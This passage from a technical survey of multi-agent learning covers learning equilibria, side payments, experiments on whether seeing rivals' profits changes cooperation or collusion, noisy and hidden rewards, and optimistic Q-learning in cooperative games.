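Bajaj and colleagues use the same combination of exploration and punishment to repair fictitious play and regret matching. Their agents explore until they know both payoff tables, then follow one of these two rules, and switch permanently to punishment if the other agent departs from it. In Game A, such a player 1 would notice if player 2 started playing Right too often and would then play Top permanently. Deviating brings no long-run gain if an agent earns at least as much from following the rule as it could earn while the other agent punished it with the most damaging single action.

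### Reaching the largest total

In Game A, the players would earn 1 point more in total at Bottom/Left than at the equilibrium. But a selfish player 1 has no reason to choose Bottom in a single round if player 2 plays Left.

Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore define a second version, Pareto efficient learning equilibrium, in which the agents can pay each other. The target is now the largest total payoff instead of a Nash equilibrium, and each agent's rule includes a payment that can depend on the actions and payoffs both have seen. Brafman and Tennenholtz assume that a payment of 1 is worth as much to either agent as 1 point of payoff. The agents explore as before, find the joint action with the largest total, and work out each agent's maximin value, which is the most it could guarantee itself alone. They then play that joint action in every round, with a payment that leaves each agent with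 at least its maximin value, and punish any deviation.

In Game A, player 1's maximin value is 1, because Bottom gives it at least 1 while Top might give it 0. Player 2's is 9, because Left gives it at least 9 while Right might give it 1. Mixing the actions doesn't improve either guarantee. At Bottom/Left, player 1 earns 5, a gain of 4 over its maximin value, and player 2 earns 11, a gain of 2. To equalise the gains, player 1 pays player 2 half the difference, which is 1. The final payoffs are 4 and 12, each 3 above the player's maximin value.

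The published proof sketch uses a different payment, in which the player with the larger gain pays the other half the *sum* of the gains. In Game A that is 3, which leaves 2 for player 1 and 14 for player 2. Both players still get more than their maximin values, but this doesn't happen in every game. Suppose the largest total comes from payoffs of 14 and 3, and the maximin values are 10 and 5. The gains are then 4 and −2, so player 1 pays 1 and player 2 ends with 4. Player 2 could have guaranteed itself 5, so it would do better to deviate and accept the punishment. Paying half the difference between the gains transfers 3 instead, which gives 11 and 6. This works in general because the largest total can't be less than the sum of the two maximin values. The theorem is therefore sound, but an implementation should use half the difference rather than the payment in the sketch.

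Even with the corrected payment, player 1 ends up with 4 in Game A, although it earned 6 in the one-shot equilibrium. It accepts this only because player 2 would otherwise play Right, which limits player 1 to 1. If the players bargained from their equilibrium payoffs of 6 and 9, player 2 would instead have to pay player 1 between 1 and 2, and a payment of 1.5 would give them 6.5 and 9.5. Both divisions add up to 16. Visible rewards let the agents find that total and enforce a division of it, but player 1's designer might well prefer an agent that plays for the one-shot equilibrium.

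The threats are also uneven. If player 2 deviates from the arrangement with payoffs of 4 and 12, player 1 punishes it by playing Top. Player 2's best reply is Left, which gives player 1 its old payoff of 6, more than the 4 it gets from cooperating. A learning equilibrium rules out profitable deviations by either player, but it doesn't require an agent to be better off when its partner complies.

### Markov games and larger groups

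Brafman and Tennenholtz extend only the version with side payments to Markov games, because there was no general result showing that a Nash equilibrium exists when agents care about their long-run average reward. The agents first learn the joint policy that maximises the sum of their rewards. They then learn the average reward each could secure if the other tried to minimise it. Finally, they follow the joint policy, make side payments that keep each agent above its secure level, and punish any agent that deviates.

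The theorem assumes that the agents have perfect monitoring and know the *mixing time* of the best joint policy, which is the number of steps after which the average total reward, from any starting state, stays within ε of its long-run level. In Clean Up, for example, a group has to clean for a while before apples appear, so its rewards in the first few steps are a poor measure of its policy. Agents that don't know the mixing time can try successively larger guesses, which Brafman and Tennenholtz call a standard but imperfect remedy.

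The learning time is polynomial in the size of the game, but games on a map are huge. A river of 100 cells, each either clean or dirty, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, before counting the positions of the agents and apples. The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with eight actions each have more than a billion joint actions, too many to try each one even once. The agents in the deep-learning experiments on these games generalise from a small sample of states, and the theorem doesn't cover such agents.

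Punishment is also harder in groups. All the agents notice a deviation at the same time, but the harshest punishment may require them to choose their random actions jointly. Brafman and Tennenholtz extend their result directly to groups if the agents can communicate. Without communication, they prove it only for games where a punishment without randomisation is severe enough.

### What people do when they see each other's profits

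The agents in these theorems follow rules designed to use visible payoffs. Experiments with people show what can happen when participants see each other's payoffs but nobody has told them how to respond.

Huck, Normann and Oechssler tested this in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* (1997), using a simulated market with four firms, each run by a participant. In every round, each firm chose how much to produce. The price was 100 minus the total quantity (or zero if that was negative), and each unit cost 1 to make. The firms' combined profit is highest when they produce 49.5 units in total. In the one-shot equilibrium they produce 79.2, and at 99 the price falls to cost and nobody makes a profit. Cooperation between the firms therefore means producing less, which is collusion from the customers' point of view.

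Huck and colleagues recruited 120 people and compared five levels of information, with six markets at each level. Each market ran for 40 rounds, and in each round after the first, a participant had a two-thirds chance of being able to change their quantity. In the Best treatment, participants knew the demand and cost conditions and saw the total quantity produced by the other three firms. In Full, they also saw each rival's quantity and profit.

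Total output over the last 35 rounds averaged 84.32 in Best and 90.68 in Full, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.023, one-tailed). At those averages, the firms' joint profit per round would be about 1,240 in Best and 750 in Full, or nearly 40 percent lower with the extra information. No group in any treatment managed to collude. In two further treatments, participants knew nothing about demand or costs. Average output was 102.14 when they saw only their own profits and 146.70 when they also saw their rivals' quantities and profits. Huck and colleagues suspected that participants in the latter treatment had not understood the situation, since they lost money in almost every round, so the comparison between Best and Full is more reliable.

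Huck and colleagues explain the effect with Fernando Vega-Redondo's 1997 model, in which each firm copies whichever firm made the highest profit in the previous round. Suppose all four firms produce the equilibrium quantity of 19.8 and earn 392 each, and then one raises its output to 22. Its own profit falls to 387, but the other firms' profits fall to 348, so it is now the most profitable. If the others copy it, all four earn 242. As long as the price is above cost, the firm that produces the most earns the most, so copying the top earner raises output until profits disappear.

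In Full, copying the most profitable firm helped explain the choices of only 6 of the 24 participants, while 16 adjusted at least partly towards the reply that would earn them the most. Huck and colleagues think the few imitators may account for the higher output. In the published version, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1999) likewise report that markets are more competitive when participants imitate. The same could happen among artificial agents if a training procedure keeps replacing weaker agents with copies of the highest earner, because that agent may have earned more by making the others earn less.

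The experiment can't show whether seeing rivals' quantities or seeing their profits caused the difference, because Full added both. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000), in *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition*, again found more competition when firms saw individual actions and profits instead of aggregate actions, but they also changed both kinds of information together.

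Fiala and Suetens (2017), in *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games*, pool published experiments to separate the two statistically. They use 50 treatments from oligopoly experiments like this one and 122 from public-goods games. In a public-goods game, each member of a group can keep their money or put some into a common pot. A unit in the pot might pay 0.4 to each member of a group of four, so the group receives 1.6 but the contributor gets back only 0.4.

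Fiala and Suetens find that, after adjusting for group size and how much the pot pays, people contributed about 12 percentage points less of their money when they saw each member's payoff, and about 6 points more when they saw each member's contribution. For oligopolies, they use a scale where 0 is the one-shot equilibrium and 1 is full collusion. Seeing individual profits lowered the score by 0.4 to 0.8, depending on the other variables in the model. In the experiment by Huck and colleagues, the score fell less, from about −0.17 in Best to about −0.39 in Full.

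The evidence on payoffs is fairly consistent, but it doesn't come from a randomised comparison. Only about one in nine public-goods treatments showed individual payoffs, and the effect in those games is significant in the full data only when the analysis controls for how much the pot pays. The negative effect persists in both kinds of game when Fiala and Suetens drop the studies designed to test feedback, so selective publication is less likely to explain it.

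In a public-goods game with the same rules for everyone, a player who knows the rules and sees every contribution can calculate every payoff. Displaying the payoffs gives that player no new information, yet people contribute less when they see them. The display may draw attention to who is earning most or how unequal earnings are. Payoff feedback made no significant difference in the first round, which suggests that people react to the payoffs they see and not to the prospect of seeing them. The result for people doesn't carry over directly to a program that computes its objective from the payoffs, because the program would behave the same way whether it read them or calculated them.

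Researchers also disagree about what people learn from their own payoffs. Contributions to public goods usually fall over time, and many researchers think this is because altruists stop giving when they see others give less. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, point out that experimenters usually show participants both their groupmates' decisions and their own payoffs, so the decline could also come from confused players learning that contributing costs them money. They separated the two kinds of information and concluded that this self-interested learning mattered more. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, reach a similar conclusion from 237 published games.

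*The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* describes a way to isolate such learning by having participants make the same decisions with a virtual "black box" instead of other people. If contributions fall there too, disappointment with other people can't be the reason. Camerer (2013) disputes the view that early generosity is mostly confusion, arguing in *Experimental, cultural, and neural evidence of deliberate prosociality* that evidence from different experiments, cultures and brain studies shows that people are prosocial rather than mistaken.

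Participants in the pooled experiments could not communicate, which may matter a great deal. Fiala and Suetens cite a Cournot experiment by Gomez-Martinez and colleagues in which firms could talk and agree to collude. In that experiment, seeing each other's profits led to more collusion. This is closer to the theorems, where the agents have a common plan and can use what they see to enforce it.

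## What changes when visible rewards are random or noisy

With fixed payoffs, two agents can fill in the whole table for Game A in four rounds. If the payoffs vary, or the agents misread them, four rounds give them only four unreliable numbers. Talebi noted in 2013 that most earlier work on uncoupled learning assumed that players receive their payoffs without noise or delay, so many of the standard results don't cover this case.

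### How many visits it takes to rank two outcomes

Suppose player 2 plays Left and player 1 wants the larger total. The total is 15 at Top/Left and 16 at Bottom/Left. If the payoffs are fixed, player 1 needs to visit each cell only once. Now suppose each payoff has independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with a standard deviation of 2.

The variances of independent quantities add, so a single observed total has a variance of 2² + 2² = 8. The average of n totals has a variance of 8/n, and the difference between two such averages has a variance of 16/n, or a standard deviation of 4/√n. The true difference is 1. For the observed difference to have the right sign with 95 percent probability, 1 must be at least 1.645 of these standard deviations:

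1 ≥ 1.645 · 4/√n, so n ≥ 43.3

Player 1 therefore needs 44 visits to each cell. After one visit to each, it would rank them correctly only 60 percent of the time.

The number of visits needed grows with the variance and with the inverse square of the gap between the options, so it depends heavily on the social term. With the objective r₁ + w · r₂, Bottom beats Top by 2w − 1. At w = 0.6 the gap is 0.2, and player 1 needs 736 visits to each cell. In Game B with w = 1, the gap is 101 and one visit is enough. A designer who doesn't know how close the options are can't tell in advance how long the agents must explore.

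The number of visits player 1 needs also depends on the source of the noise and the number of agents. If player 1 knows its own payoffs exactly and misreads only player 2's, it needs 22 visits. If a common shock shifts both payoffs by the same amount, the errors reinforce each other in the total and player 1 needs 87. In a group of ten agents with independent noise and the same gap of 1 in the total, it needs 217.

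This is a problem for the efficient learning equilibrium, because Brafman and Tennenholtz's agents mark an entry as known after one visit and never revise it. With the noise above, one visit to each cell leaves a 36 percent chance that Bottom looks like player 1's better reply to Left, even though Top is better. If the payoffs are random but both players see the same draws, they calculate the same table and agree on what to play, even when the table is wrong. If each player misreads the payoffs separately, their tables may differ. Player 1 might then play its part in one equilibrium while player 2 plays its part in another, and each might start punishing the other for deviating. Averaging many visits before marking an entry as known makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

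### Inequality that exists only in the noise

Noise in a weighted sum of rewards averages out with enough data. If player 1 reads player 2's reward of 9 as 7 in one round and 11 in the next, the sum is too low in the first round and too high by the same amount in the second. The errors don't cancel this way under inequity aversion, which penalizes an agent both for being behind and for being ahead, so errors in either direction can add a penalty.

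Suppose two agents have the same mean reward, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation s on each. The difference between their rewards then has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √2 · s. The average size of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so the average gap between the agents is 2s/√π. Half of this comes from rounds when agent 1 is behind, which cost it α per point, and half from rounds when it is ahead, which cost it β per point:

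expected penalty = (α + β) · s/√π ≈ 0.56 · (α + β) · s

With Hughes and colleagues' α of 5, the penalty is about 2.8s for inequality that doesn't exist in the means.

The agent will learn to avoid actions with noisier rewards, because their expected penalty is larger. A penalty that was the same for every action wouldn't change its behavior. Suppose one joint action gives both agents exactly 1, while another gives them 5 on average with a standard deviation of 2. With α = 5 and β = 0.05, the second has an expected penalty of 5.7 and is worth −0.7 to the agent. The agent therefore prefers the first, and each agent earns 4 points less per round on average.

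Comparing an agent with more partners doesn't reduce the expected penalty, because each comparison has the same bias. Hughes and colleagues compare running traces of rewards instead of single rewards. With γλ = 0.9, a trace multiplies the mean reward by 10 and the standard deviation of the noise by only about 2.3, so the noise is smaller relative to the mean. But the noise is larger in absolute terms, which raises the expected penalty for agents with equal means to about 6.5s per step.

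The bias shrinks when the players' average rewards differ. At Top/Left in Game A, where player 2 is 3 points ahead on average, noise with a standard deviation of 2 adds only about 1.1 to player 1's penalty of 15. A common shock, which shifts both rewards by the same amount, causes no bias because it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. However, it doubles the number of visits needed to rank the totals.

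### Realised or expected inequality

Replacing each reward with its predicted mean removes the bias but can hide real inequality. Mohamed and colleagues mention this caveat to their method, in which each agent uses its own model to predict the others' rewards. When an agent's observations don't fully determine a reward, a model fitted by regression predicts the reward's mean, so inequity aversion calculated from the predictions can differ from that calculated from the actual rewards.

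Suppose that in every round a coin toss gives 10 to one agent and 0 to the other. The model predicts 5 for each, so the penalty computed from its predictions is zero. The actual rewards differ by 10 every round, and with α = 5 and β = 0.05 the penalty averages about 25. Because the penalty is a convex function of the rewards (its graph never bends downward), computing it from mean rewards can underestimate the average penalty but never overestimate it.

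If only the observations are noisy, the designer should want the agent to respond to the inequality that remains after averaging. The right response is harder to judge when the rewards themselves are random. An agent that drew a reward of 0 really is worse off, but a random draw may be the fairest way to share out an unpleasant job.

In the two-agent Escape Room, for example, one agent must pull the lever and lose 1 so that the other can leave and earn 10. If they toss a coin to decide who does which, each expects to earn 4.5, so there is no expected inequality. But the realised gap is always 11, which gives each agent an expected penalty of about 27.8 with the same α and β. Agents that compare realised rewards in a single episode would therefore prefer to leave the door shut and earn nothing, even though a coin toss is as equal as the game allows.

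A reasonable compromise is to compare realised totals over a period long enough for luck to even out. In the coin-toss example above, the typical gap between the agents' totals is 20 percent of one agent's average total after 100 rounds and 2 percent after 10,000. But a longer period makes the agent slower to notice real exploitation, and a late penalty may no longer help. If a single bad draw does lasting harm, the designer should compare realised outcomes without averaging that draw with later luck.

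### Learners that remember only the best outcome

Randomness can also make agents too optimistic. This happens even in games where all agents receive one shared reward, so that each knows exactly what the others earned. An agent that doesn't see the others' actions still can't tell whether a low reward came from its own action or from someone else's. The climbing game, a standard test, shows why this matters. The cells give the reward that both agents receive:

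| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 1 plays c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

While agent 2 is still exploring and picks each action equally often, agent 1 averages −6.3 from a, −5.7 from b and 1.7 from c. A learner that relies on these averages tends to choose c, although both agents must play a to get the best outcome.

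Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed distributed Q-learning to solve this problem. As Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) describe it in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, after each action the agent adds the reward to the discounted value of the best action in the next state. If this sum is higher than its stored value for the action, the agent raises the stored value to match, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. In the climbing game, agent 1 ends up with values of 11 for a, 7 for b and 5 for c. The agent also keeps its current choice until another action has a strictly higher value, which stops two agents from choosing actions that belong to different but equally good outcomes. With both rules, the agents find an optimal joint policy in any deterministic game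 with a shared reward.

For repeated matrix games, Brafman and Tennenholtz use a simpler version. The agents play at random for long enough to try every joint action, and then each repeats the action it was playing when it first received its highest payoff. Both receive that payoff in the same round, so they coordinate without seeing each other's actions. In a three-by-three game, 45 random rounds give at least a 95 percent chance of trying all nine joint actions. The method is an efficient learning equilibrium under strict imperfect monitoring, but it relies on fixed payoffs.

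Suppose one joint action always gives 5 and another gives 10 or −10 with equal probability. The second averages 0, but an optimistic learner stores 10 for it the first time it gives 10 and never lowers that value. The first 10 has a 97 percent chance of coming within five tries. Once the learner has stored 10, it chooses the second action and earns 5 points less per round on average. Gaussian noise is worse because the highest draw keeps rising. With a standard deviation of 2, the stored value is about 5 too high after 100 tries and 6.5 too high after 1,000.

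When two agents each repeat the action from their highest-reward round, a shared random reward leads both back to the same round, even if its reward was high only by chance. If each agent receives its own noisy reading of the reward, they may go back to different rounds and repeat actions that work poorly together.

Matignon and colleagues tested several learners on the climbing game and on two random versions. In the first, the 7 in the centre became 14 or 0 with equal probability. In the second, every cell paid one of two amounts. The table shows how often the agents found the best joint action in 500 trials (a dash means that they didn't test it):

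| Learner | Fixed payoffs | Random centre | All cells random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16% | – | – |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 7% | – |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 58% |

Hysteretic learners raise a value quickly after a better-than-expected reward and lower it slowly after a worse one. The ratio x of the slow learning rate to the fast one controls how optimistic they are. With small learning rates, the value of the gamble settles near 10 · (1 − x)/(1 + x), which is below the sure 5 only if x is above one third. But in the climbing game, against a partner that picks at random, agent 1 prefers a only if x is below one fifth. No single ratio works for both, because the learner has to give losses enough weight to reject the gamble but little enough to prefer a in the climbing game. In another game, Matignon and colleagues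 likewise set the ratio lower with fixed rewards (0.1) than with random ones (0.5). A designer who doesn't know whether losses come from chance or from a partner's exploration can't choose the ratio this way.

Lenient learners start out optimistic about each action and become less so each time they choose it. In the gamble, such a learner would first store a value near 10 and later lower it towards 0. By then its partner should also be exploring less, so counting losses does less harm. Matignon and colleagues found the timing too difficult to tune for their comparison because the leniency and exploration schedules interact.

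The frequency-based method, FMQ, checks how often an action produces its best reward. In Matignon and colleagues' improved version, an action's score is

score = F · (best reward) + (1 − F) · (average reward)

where F is the recent frequency of the best reward. If the agents coordinate in a deterministic game, F approaches 1 and the learner stays optimistic. If b pays 14 or 0, F is about one half and b scores 0.5 · 14 + 0.5 · 7 = 10.5 when both agents play it. This is just below the 11 that they get from a. The method is still biased towards risky actions, however. The gamble between 10 and −10 scores exactly 5, which ties with the sure 5, and a gamble between 12 and −12 would beat it. The method as published also works only for matrix games.

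Optimism can fail even when every reward is fixed, because a lucky change of state has the same effect as a lucky reward. In one test, two agents hunted a prey that moved at random, and they lost points for colliding or attacking without support. After training, distributed Q-learners received nearly twice as many penalties as hysteretic learners and made about 25 captures per trial, compared with about 40. The same risk applies to a team version of Commons Harvest, where an optimistic agent that had once seen a nearly empty patch regrow would expect it to regrow again.

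This kind of bias may not always do much harm. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) adds a penalty when a single agent's value estimates violate certain inequalities over several steps, which is biased in theory when the environment is random. In tests with noise added to the agent's actions, the method did at least as well as ordinary one-step learning at every noise level. That is encouraging for tasks where luck evens out over many small steps, but the tests had no second learner and no noise in the rewards.

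### When noise looks like defection

Agents that sustain cooperation by threatening to punish defection must decide whether the other agent has defected. In a matrix game where they see each other's actions, random payoffs don't affect that decision. Noise matters when agents misread actions or have to infer them from rewards. In consequentialist conditional cooperation, an agent judges its partner by the rewards the agent itself receives. This is often the practical choice in Markov games, where a single action may not show whether an agent is defecting. For example, an agent that walks away from the river in Clean Up may be shirking, or it may have already cleaned for a long time.

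In Brafman and Tennenholtz's example of the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 if they cooperate and −5 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and its victim −10. Suppose player 1 cooperates and sees only its own payoff, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 4. If it suspects defection whenever the payoff is below −4, halfway between 2 and −10, it will be wrong 6.7 percent of the time, whether player 2 cooperates or defects. Averaging four rounds lowers the error rate to about 0.1 percent, but a defector gets 8 points more per round than it would by cooperating, so it can gain 32 points before player 1 reacts.

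Permanent punishment works badly when observations are noisy. If each player misreads one move in a hundred, the first false alarm comes after about 50 rounds on average, and both players get −5 from then on. Brafman and Tennenholtz's agents also punish permanently. *Robust Learning Equilibrium* (2012) extends the idea of a learning equilibrium to failures of the monitoring device in auctions, but it assumes that the environment eventually stabilises, so it covers a sensor that is eventually repaired but not one that remains slightly inaccurate.

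Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, also fails to sustain cooperation when players misread moves. If player 1 mistakes a cooperative move for defection, it defects in the next round. Player 2 copies that defection one round later, when player 1 is cooperating again, and the two keep taking turns to defect. They average 0 a round until another misreading brings them back to cooperation or leads them both to defect. In the long run, all four combinations of moves occur equally often, so each player averages −0.75 instead of 2. This long-run average is the same for any error rate strictly between zero and one, though a lower rate delays the first cycle.

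Generous tit-for-tat sometimes cooperates after an apparent defection. With the same error rate of one in a hundred, players that forgive 30 percent of the time average about 1.9. Forgiving much more often would make defection worthwhile. A player gains 8 points by defecting once and loses 12 if the other player retaliates, so even without errors, the other player must retaliate at least two thirds of the time to deter defection. A designer needs to know the other player's payoffs to set the forgiveness rate, because they determine how much that player gains from defecting.

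Contrite tit-for-tat keeps track of who is at fault. A player that defects by accident accepts one retaliation without answering it, and then both return to cooperation. This works when both players see the accident, but not when one privately misreads a move. If player 1 misreads player 2's cooperation as defection, it believes its retaliation is justified, while player 2 sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates in turn. Player 1 then sees a second offence, and the cycle continues.

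If both players see the same noisy signal, they can start and stop punishing together. Edward Green and Robert Porter used this idea in a 1984 model of a cartel whose members see the market price but not each other's output. Because demand varies at random, the firms can't tell whether a low price comes from cheating or weak demand. When the price falls below a trigger, they all compete for a fixed period and then cooperate again. In equilibrium no firm cheats, but weak demand still sets off price wars. Without those price wars, firms would profit from cheating.

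The prisoner's dilemma above gives an idea of how much noise can reduce payoffs. Suppose a shared signal falsely indicates defection in 6.7 percent of cooperative rounds and detects 93.3 percent of real defections. If the players are patient, one round of mutual defection after each alarm is too little to deter cheating, but two rounds are enough. The players then average about 1.2 a round and lose the other 0.8 to punishments triggered by false alarms.

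*An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pai, Roth and Ullman, 2018) notes that folk theorems hold for patient players in almost all models of repeated games, including those where players see different noisy signals. In principle, then, noise need not destroy cooperation. *Approximate efficiency in repeated games with side-payments and correlated signals* (Chan and Zhang, 2016) shows that sufficiently patient players who can communicate and pay each other can get close to the largest total payoff, even if deviations are statistically undetectable. This result holds for any game in which players can see their own payoffs, the best joint action is unique, and every signal is possible after every joint action.

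But real agents have a fixed degree of patience, and Pai and colleagues show that the folk theorems may then be of little use. They measure how much signals reveal about any one player's action using differential privacy, a standard that computer scientists developed to limit what published data reveal about one person. If the signals reveal little enough, players in any equilibrium of the repeated game must play something close to a one-shot equilibrium in every round.

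The prisoner's dilemma shows why. With a discount factor of 0.9, a player facing permanent mutual defection would lose 7 points in every later round, which is worth 63 points today. Cheating gains 8 points now. The threat can therefore work only if cheating raises the chance of punishment by at least 8/63, or about 13 percentage points. A signal about one opponent might easily be informative enough for this. But if a hundred agents see only how many apples the whole group has eaten, one free-rider will barely change the number. In a large group, seeing each agent's reward with some noise may therefore be more useful for enforcing cooperation than seeing the exact total.

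Learning agents may also fail to find an equilibrium that exists. In *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024) prove that independent, limited-memory Q-learners that see each other's actions can sustain almost any payoffs the folk theorem allows. The paper also extends its framework to imperfect monitoring. The Q-learning guarantee assumes that agents start with value estimates close to those of the equilibrium, so it shows that cooperation can survive further learning, but not that agents starting from scratch will reach it.

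Noise can even help agents overcome social dilemmas. Barfuss and Mann (2022), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, studied agents that treat noisy or incomplete observations of the environment as its true state. These agents overcame social dilemmas in some games, but in others the same kind of uncertainty led to what Barfuss and Mann call catastrophic limit cycles, in which learning keeps cycling instead of settling. The noise was in the agents' observations of their environment, so we can't directly infer from this result what noisy rewards would do.

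## What cannot be guaranteed when rewards are hidden

Noisy rewards are slow to learn, but an agent that averages over enough rounds can still recover them. If it can't see the other agents' rewards at all, it has to infer them from what the others do, and the others may then gain by acting as if their rewards were different.

### Pretending to be in the other game

Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that an efficient learning equilibrium doesn't always exist under imperfect monitoring, where players see both actions but only their own payoffs. Their proof uses two games that give Player 1 the same payoff for each pair of actions. The only equilibrium is Top/Left in Game A, with payoffs of 6 and 9, and Bottom/Right in Game B, with payoffs of 1 and 500.

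Suppose such an equilibrium existed. Its two rules would give both players roughly their equilibrium payoffs in every game, and neither player could gain by abandoning its rule. In Game A, player 1 would have to average nearly 6. Only Top/Left gives player 1 that much, so the players would play it in nearly every round. In Game B, player 2 would have to average nearly 500, so the players would play Bottom/Right in nearly every round.

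Now suppose the game is A, but player 2 runs its rule on the payoffs from Game B. For example, it enters 0 instead of 9 after Top/Left and 500 instead of 10 after Bottom/Right. It then moves exactly as an honest player 2 would in Game B. Player 1 can't detect the difference from its own payoffs, so it also behaves as it would in Game B. The players end up at Bottom/Right, where player 2 gets 10 instead of 9 and player 1 gets 1 instead of 6. Player 2 has gained by abandoning its rule, which contradicts the assumption that the rules were in equilibrium.

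The definition allows small shortfalls and small gains, but it still cannot be met. With a tolerance of 0.1, honest players must spend at least 90 percent of their rounds at Top/Left in Game A, which gives player 2 at most 9.2 on average. Player 2 gets more than 9.99 by pretending. The same argument works for any tolerance below about 0.33.

Player 2 benefits from the pretence only in the long run. In any single round of Game A, it would do better with Left, whatever player 1 does. It plays Right because this eventually moves player 1 from Top to Bottom. Player 1 could prevent this by always playing Top, and player 2 would then go back to Left in Game A. But in Game B, always playing Top would leave the players with 0 and 100 instead of 1 and 500.

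### What the theorem depends on

The theorem depends on the requirement that player 1 get its equilibrium payoff of 6 in Game A. Suppose we drop that requirement and player 1 always plays Bottom. Player 2 tries both columns and keeps the better one, but switches permanently to Right if player 1 ever plays Top. The players then get 5 and 11 in Game A, and 1 and 500 in Game B. Neither player has a reason to deviate, because player 2 already gets its highest possible payoff in both games, and player 1 can get at most 1 once player 2 has switched to Right.

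These rules also reach the largest total in each game, 16 in Game A and 501 in Game B. They fail to be an efficient learning equilibrium only because player 1 gets 5 in Game A instead of 6. So in this pair of games, a designer who cares only about the total can maximize it without showing either player the other's payoffs. Brafman and Tennenholtz state that their version of the equilibrium with side payments, which aims at the largest total, is also not guaranteed to exist under imperfect monitoring. They give no separate proof, and one would need a different pair of games.

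The gain from pretending can be much larger than 1 point. Suppose player 2's payoffs in the bottom row of Game A were 901 for Left and 900 for Right. Left would still dominate, and the only equilibrium would still be Top/Left, where player 2 gets 9. But pretending would lead to Bottom/Right, where player 2 would get 900, a hundred times what it would get by being honest.

Bajaj and colleagues use such pairs to extend the theorem. They call a learning algorithm c-rational if deviating from it never multiplies an agent's long-run payoff by more than c. They show that under imperfect monitoring, for any constant c, some classes of games have no c-rational algorithm. This holds even if player 1 knows its own payoff table and that the game is one of only two. However, their proof assumes that the algorithm leads to the equilibrium of each game when both agents follow it. This result also does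 not rule out always playing Bottom, because that gives player 2 the full 901, so player 2 has nothing to gain by pretending.

Hidden rewards also don't reduce what an agent can guarantee itself. When player 2 deceives player 1 in Game A, player 1 still gets 1, its maximin value. It loses 5 further points, which it could get only with player 2's cooperation. *As Safe As It Gets*, by Kuminov and Tennenholtz, gives a polynomial-time algorithm that gets an agent close to its maximin value in an unknown game with several stages. The agent needs to see only the current state, its own actions and its own payoffs, but the game must include an action that resets it.

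### Games whose structure reveals the payoffs

The non-existence theorem applies to rules that must work in every game. If the designer knows a game belongs to a narrower class, the agents may be able to work out the hidden payoffs.

In a common-interest game, all agents receive the same payoff, so none has a reason to mislead the others. Brafman and Tennenholtz's random-play algorithm, in which agents play randomly and then each repeats the action from its best round, is therefore an efficient learning equilibrium. To decide how long to explore, the agents need to know how many actions each has, or at least an upper limit. With two agents and ten actions each, about 760 random rounds give a 95 percent chance of trying all 100 joint actions. The bound in the published proof grows with the fourth power of the number of actions and would give roughly 76,000 rounds, so it is a poor guide to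 how long an implementation should explore.

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so an agent can find the other's payoff by changing the sign of its own. Bajaj and colleagues say only that a c-rational algorithm may exist for zero-sum and common-interest games. An efficient learning equilibrium does exist for these games, because players who can calculate each other's payoffs can run the algorithm for perfect monitoring unchanged. The same is true of any game in which the players know a formula that gives the other's payoff from their own. Zero-sum games are of little interest to a designer who wants cooperation, though, because the players' combined payoff is always zero.

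Symmetric games are more useful because each player can work out the other's payoffs from its own once they have tried every joint action. Swapping the players' actions swaps their payoffs, so what player 2 gets when player 1 plays a and player 2 plays b is what player 1 would get if it played b and player 2 played a. But a deviating player can avoid the joint actions that would reveal its payoffs. If player 2 never plays a, player 1 never finds out what player 2 earns by playing b against a, and so can't work out how to punish player 2.

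A learner that sees no payoffs, not even its own, can still do as well as its opponent in a symmetric game by copying the opponent without becoming predictable. If it simply repeated the opponent's last move, it would lose badly at rock-paper-scissors, since an opponent that had just played rock would know to play paper next. Feldman, Kalai and Tennenholtz found this copying method in 2010, and *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs* (Ablin and Cohen, 2025) extends it to Markov games.

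Ablin and Cohen's version of the algorithm uses a table of made-up payoffs, all starting at zero. In each round, the learner plays the strategy that would guarantee it the highest payoff if the table were real. Suppose it plays rock and the opponent plays paper. The learner lowers the made-up payoff for playing rock against paper and raises the one for paper against rock by the same amount. Rock now looks risky, so the learner avoids repeating the loss until it has played paper against rock about as often. In a symmetric zero-sum game, the payoffs from these two pairings cancel out. With n actions and T rounds, the learner's total payoff stays within a constant multiple of n√T of zero, so its average loss per round shrinks towards zero even if the opponent knows the whole game.

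In symmetric games that aren't zero-sum, copying keeps the two players' average payoffs nearly equal, which is enough to sustain play that earns the largest total payoff. The players first explore to find the joint action with the largest total, then alternate between it and its mirror image. In the two-agent Escape Room, for example, they would take turns pulling the lever and average 4.5 each. If one player deviates, the other starts copying it. Both then earn about the same, and together they can't earn more than the largest total, so the deviator gets at most half of it. It was already getting half, so it gains nothing by deviating. However, copying alone doesn't produce cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that copies a constant defector also ends up defecting.

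For Markov games, Ablin and Cohen require symmetry in each state, meaning that swapping the players' actions there swaps their payoffs. They also considered definitions based on the value of the whole game, which seem less restrictive, and proved that any zero-sum game meeting them is equivalent to one that is symmetric in each state. The learner keeps a separate table for each state, like the one described above, and doesn't need to know how the states change.

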